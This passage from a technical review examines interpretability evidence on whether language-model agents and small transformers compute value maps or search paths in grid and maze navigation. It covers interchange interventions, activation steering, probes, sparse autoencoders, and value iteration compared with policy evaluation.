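The matched prompts closely resemble the base and source inputs of an interchange intervention. They differ in a single cell, and the distance calculation predicts exactly how the four values should change. A researcher would run the model on the prompt with the free cell, copy in activations from the prompt with the blocked cell, and check whether the model made the move favoured by the distances when the cell is blocked.

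NVT uses the pairs only to fit B. It then adds a calculated vector to runs on other maps, which makes it an edit. The edit can be much larger than any natural difference. Two valid moves from the same cell can differ by at most 2 in remaining distance, because the agent can always step back and take the other move. At α = 12.5, the strength used for both Qwen models on the grid, the edit is calculated to add a gap of 12.5.

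*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports interchange interventions in GPT-OSS-20B on fully visible 7×7 grids. The base and source inputs differed in the position of the agent or the goal and shared no best move. Before the swap, the model chose a best move in both. Copying activations at any one of three layers never changed the move in 456 runs. Copying them at all layers at once did change it, either at the tokens that describe the grid or at the token just before the answer. The move did not change in 144 control runs where the best move should have stayed the same.

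The all-layer result provides little evidence about search, because copying every layer at the tokens that describe the grid is almost the same as giving the model the source grid. The single-layer result is more informative, although it seems to conflict with NVT, which changed 16.9% of the same model's decisions by editing only layer 20. The single-layer swaps covered layers 7, 15 and 23, so they may have missed the relevant layer. NVT's edit also targeted a gap of 4 steps in this model, twice the natural maximum, so it may have worked because it was unnaturally strong.

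The matched prompts could support a more specific test. Luo and colleagues kept only those pairs in which the blocked cell changed the distance for at least one other move. In the pairs they discarded, the map changes but those distances don't, so copying a part of the activations that holds only move values should leave the model's choice unchanged. Similarly, if two different walls produce the same four distances, copying that part of the activations from either prompt should have the same effect. If the effects differed, the copied activations would contain information about the walls themselves.

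### A transformer that follows an angle

A probe can also read values from a network that calculates something else. *From Memories to Maps* (Fang and Rajan, 2025) studied this in a three-layer transformer trained for in-context reinforcement learning, in which a network adapts to a new environment using examples in its input, without changing its weights. The input records an exploratory walk through an open 5×5 grid with a hidden reward, and the network must give the best move from a query cell. Each grid uses new random vectors for its cells, so the network can't memorise them.

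Linear probes could read the value of the query cell, which Fang and Rajan defined as γ^d, where d is the number of moves to the reward. But the probes were more accurate when d was the straight-line distance to the reward. With the reward at (1,1), the cells (5,1) and (3,3) are both four moves away, so with γ = 0.8 value iteration gives both a value of 0.41. Straight-line distance gives (3,3) a value of 0.53. The better fit for straight-line distance suggests that the probes were detecting the geometry of the grid.

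Fang and Rajan also tested whether the network plans a path when it chooses a move. Gradients showed that the choice depended mainly on recorded steps near the query cell and the reward, and hardly at all on those in between. The network still chose correctly when they prevented the query from attending to any step that involved a given intermediate cell on the route.

In the proposed mechanism, the network works out the positions of the query cell and the reward, calculates the angle between them, and moves in that direction. Probes could read both the position and the angle by the second layer. Blocking attention in that layer to steps near either end of the route reduced performance. This mechanism would also explain why the network took shortcuts through cells missing from the recorded walk in over 60% of tests, compared with 2% for random moves.

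Following an angle works on an open grid but not behind a wall, so it can't explain the detour distances that Luo and colleagues decoded. The attention test also covers only what the query reads at the moment of choice. The network could have combined information among the recorded steps before then, and it apparently did in a second task, which used mazes shaped like binary trees. In these mazes, probes could identify which recorded steps lay on the route from the root to the reward, first for steps near the two ends and later for those in the middle. This looks more like a growing path than a value map, since values could be decoded only within two or three steps of the reward.

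Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, reached a more favourable conclusion about values. They gave Llama 3 70B a record of an agent learning to cross a 5×5 grid and asked it to predict the agent's moves. Some features in the model's activations correlated with the agent's move values, and others with its temporal-difference errors, the gap between the old value of a move and the reward plus the discounted value of what followed. Setting four of the error features to zero made the predictions worse and weakened the later correlations with the values, while removing unrelated features had little effect. This shows that the error features matter, but not that they update values by any particular rule. They also track learning over repeated attempts, not a search before a single move.

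### What value iteration would require

A claim of value iteration needs a value for every cell, and evidence that each value is recalculated from its neighbours. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Attention*, constructed a transformer that comes close. It receives a record of transitions between states, and each layer updates a stored value for every state visited:

v′(s) = v(s) + Σ_k K_k(s) [ R_k + γ v(next_k) − v(from_k) ]

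Transition k goes from state from_k to state next_k with reward R_k. The attention weights K_k(s) add up to 1 and are largest for transitions that start from states similar to s. If all the weight falls on transitions from s itself, the new value is the average of R_k + γ v(next_k) over those transitions.

This is policy evaluation, which calculates the value of continuing to behave as in the record. Value iteration uses the best move instead of the average. Suppose the record shows a cell leading equally often to two others, worth 1 and 0.5, with no immediate reward and a discount factor of 0.9. Value iteration gives the cell 0.9 and averaging gives it 0.675. If a swap lowers the 0.5 to 0, value iteration still gives 0.9, but averaging gives 0.45.

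The 25-cell distance map is the obvious place to start in a language-model agent. Luo and colleagues report its average error at each layer, but value iteration also predicts that cells near the goal become accurate before distant ones. A researcher could then copy one cell's value from a matched prompt and check at every later layer whether the change spreads and fades as it did in the corridor example. Edits along the move-value probe's directions had little effect, so finding the direction for each cell would probably require distributed alignment search. If all 25 distances become readable at the same layer, the updates may have taken place at earlier tokens, and a swap at the last token would come too late to test them.
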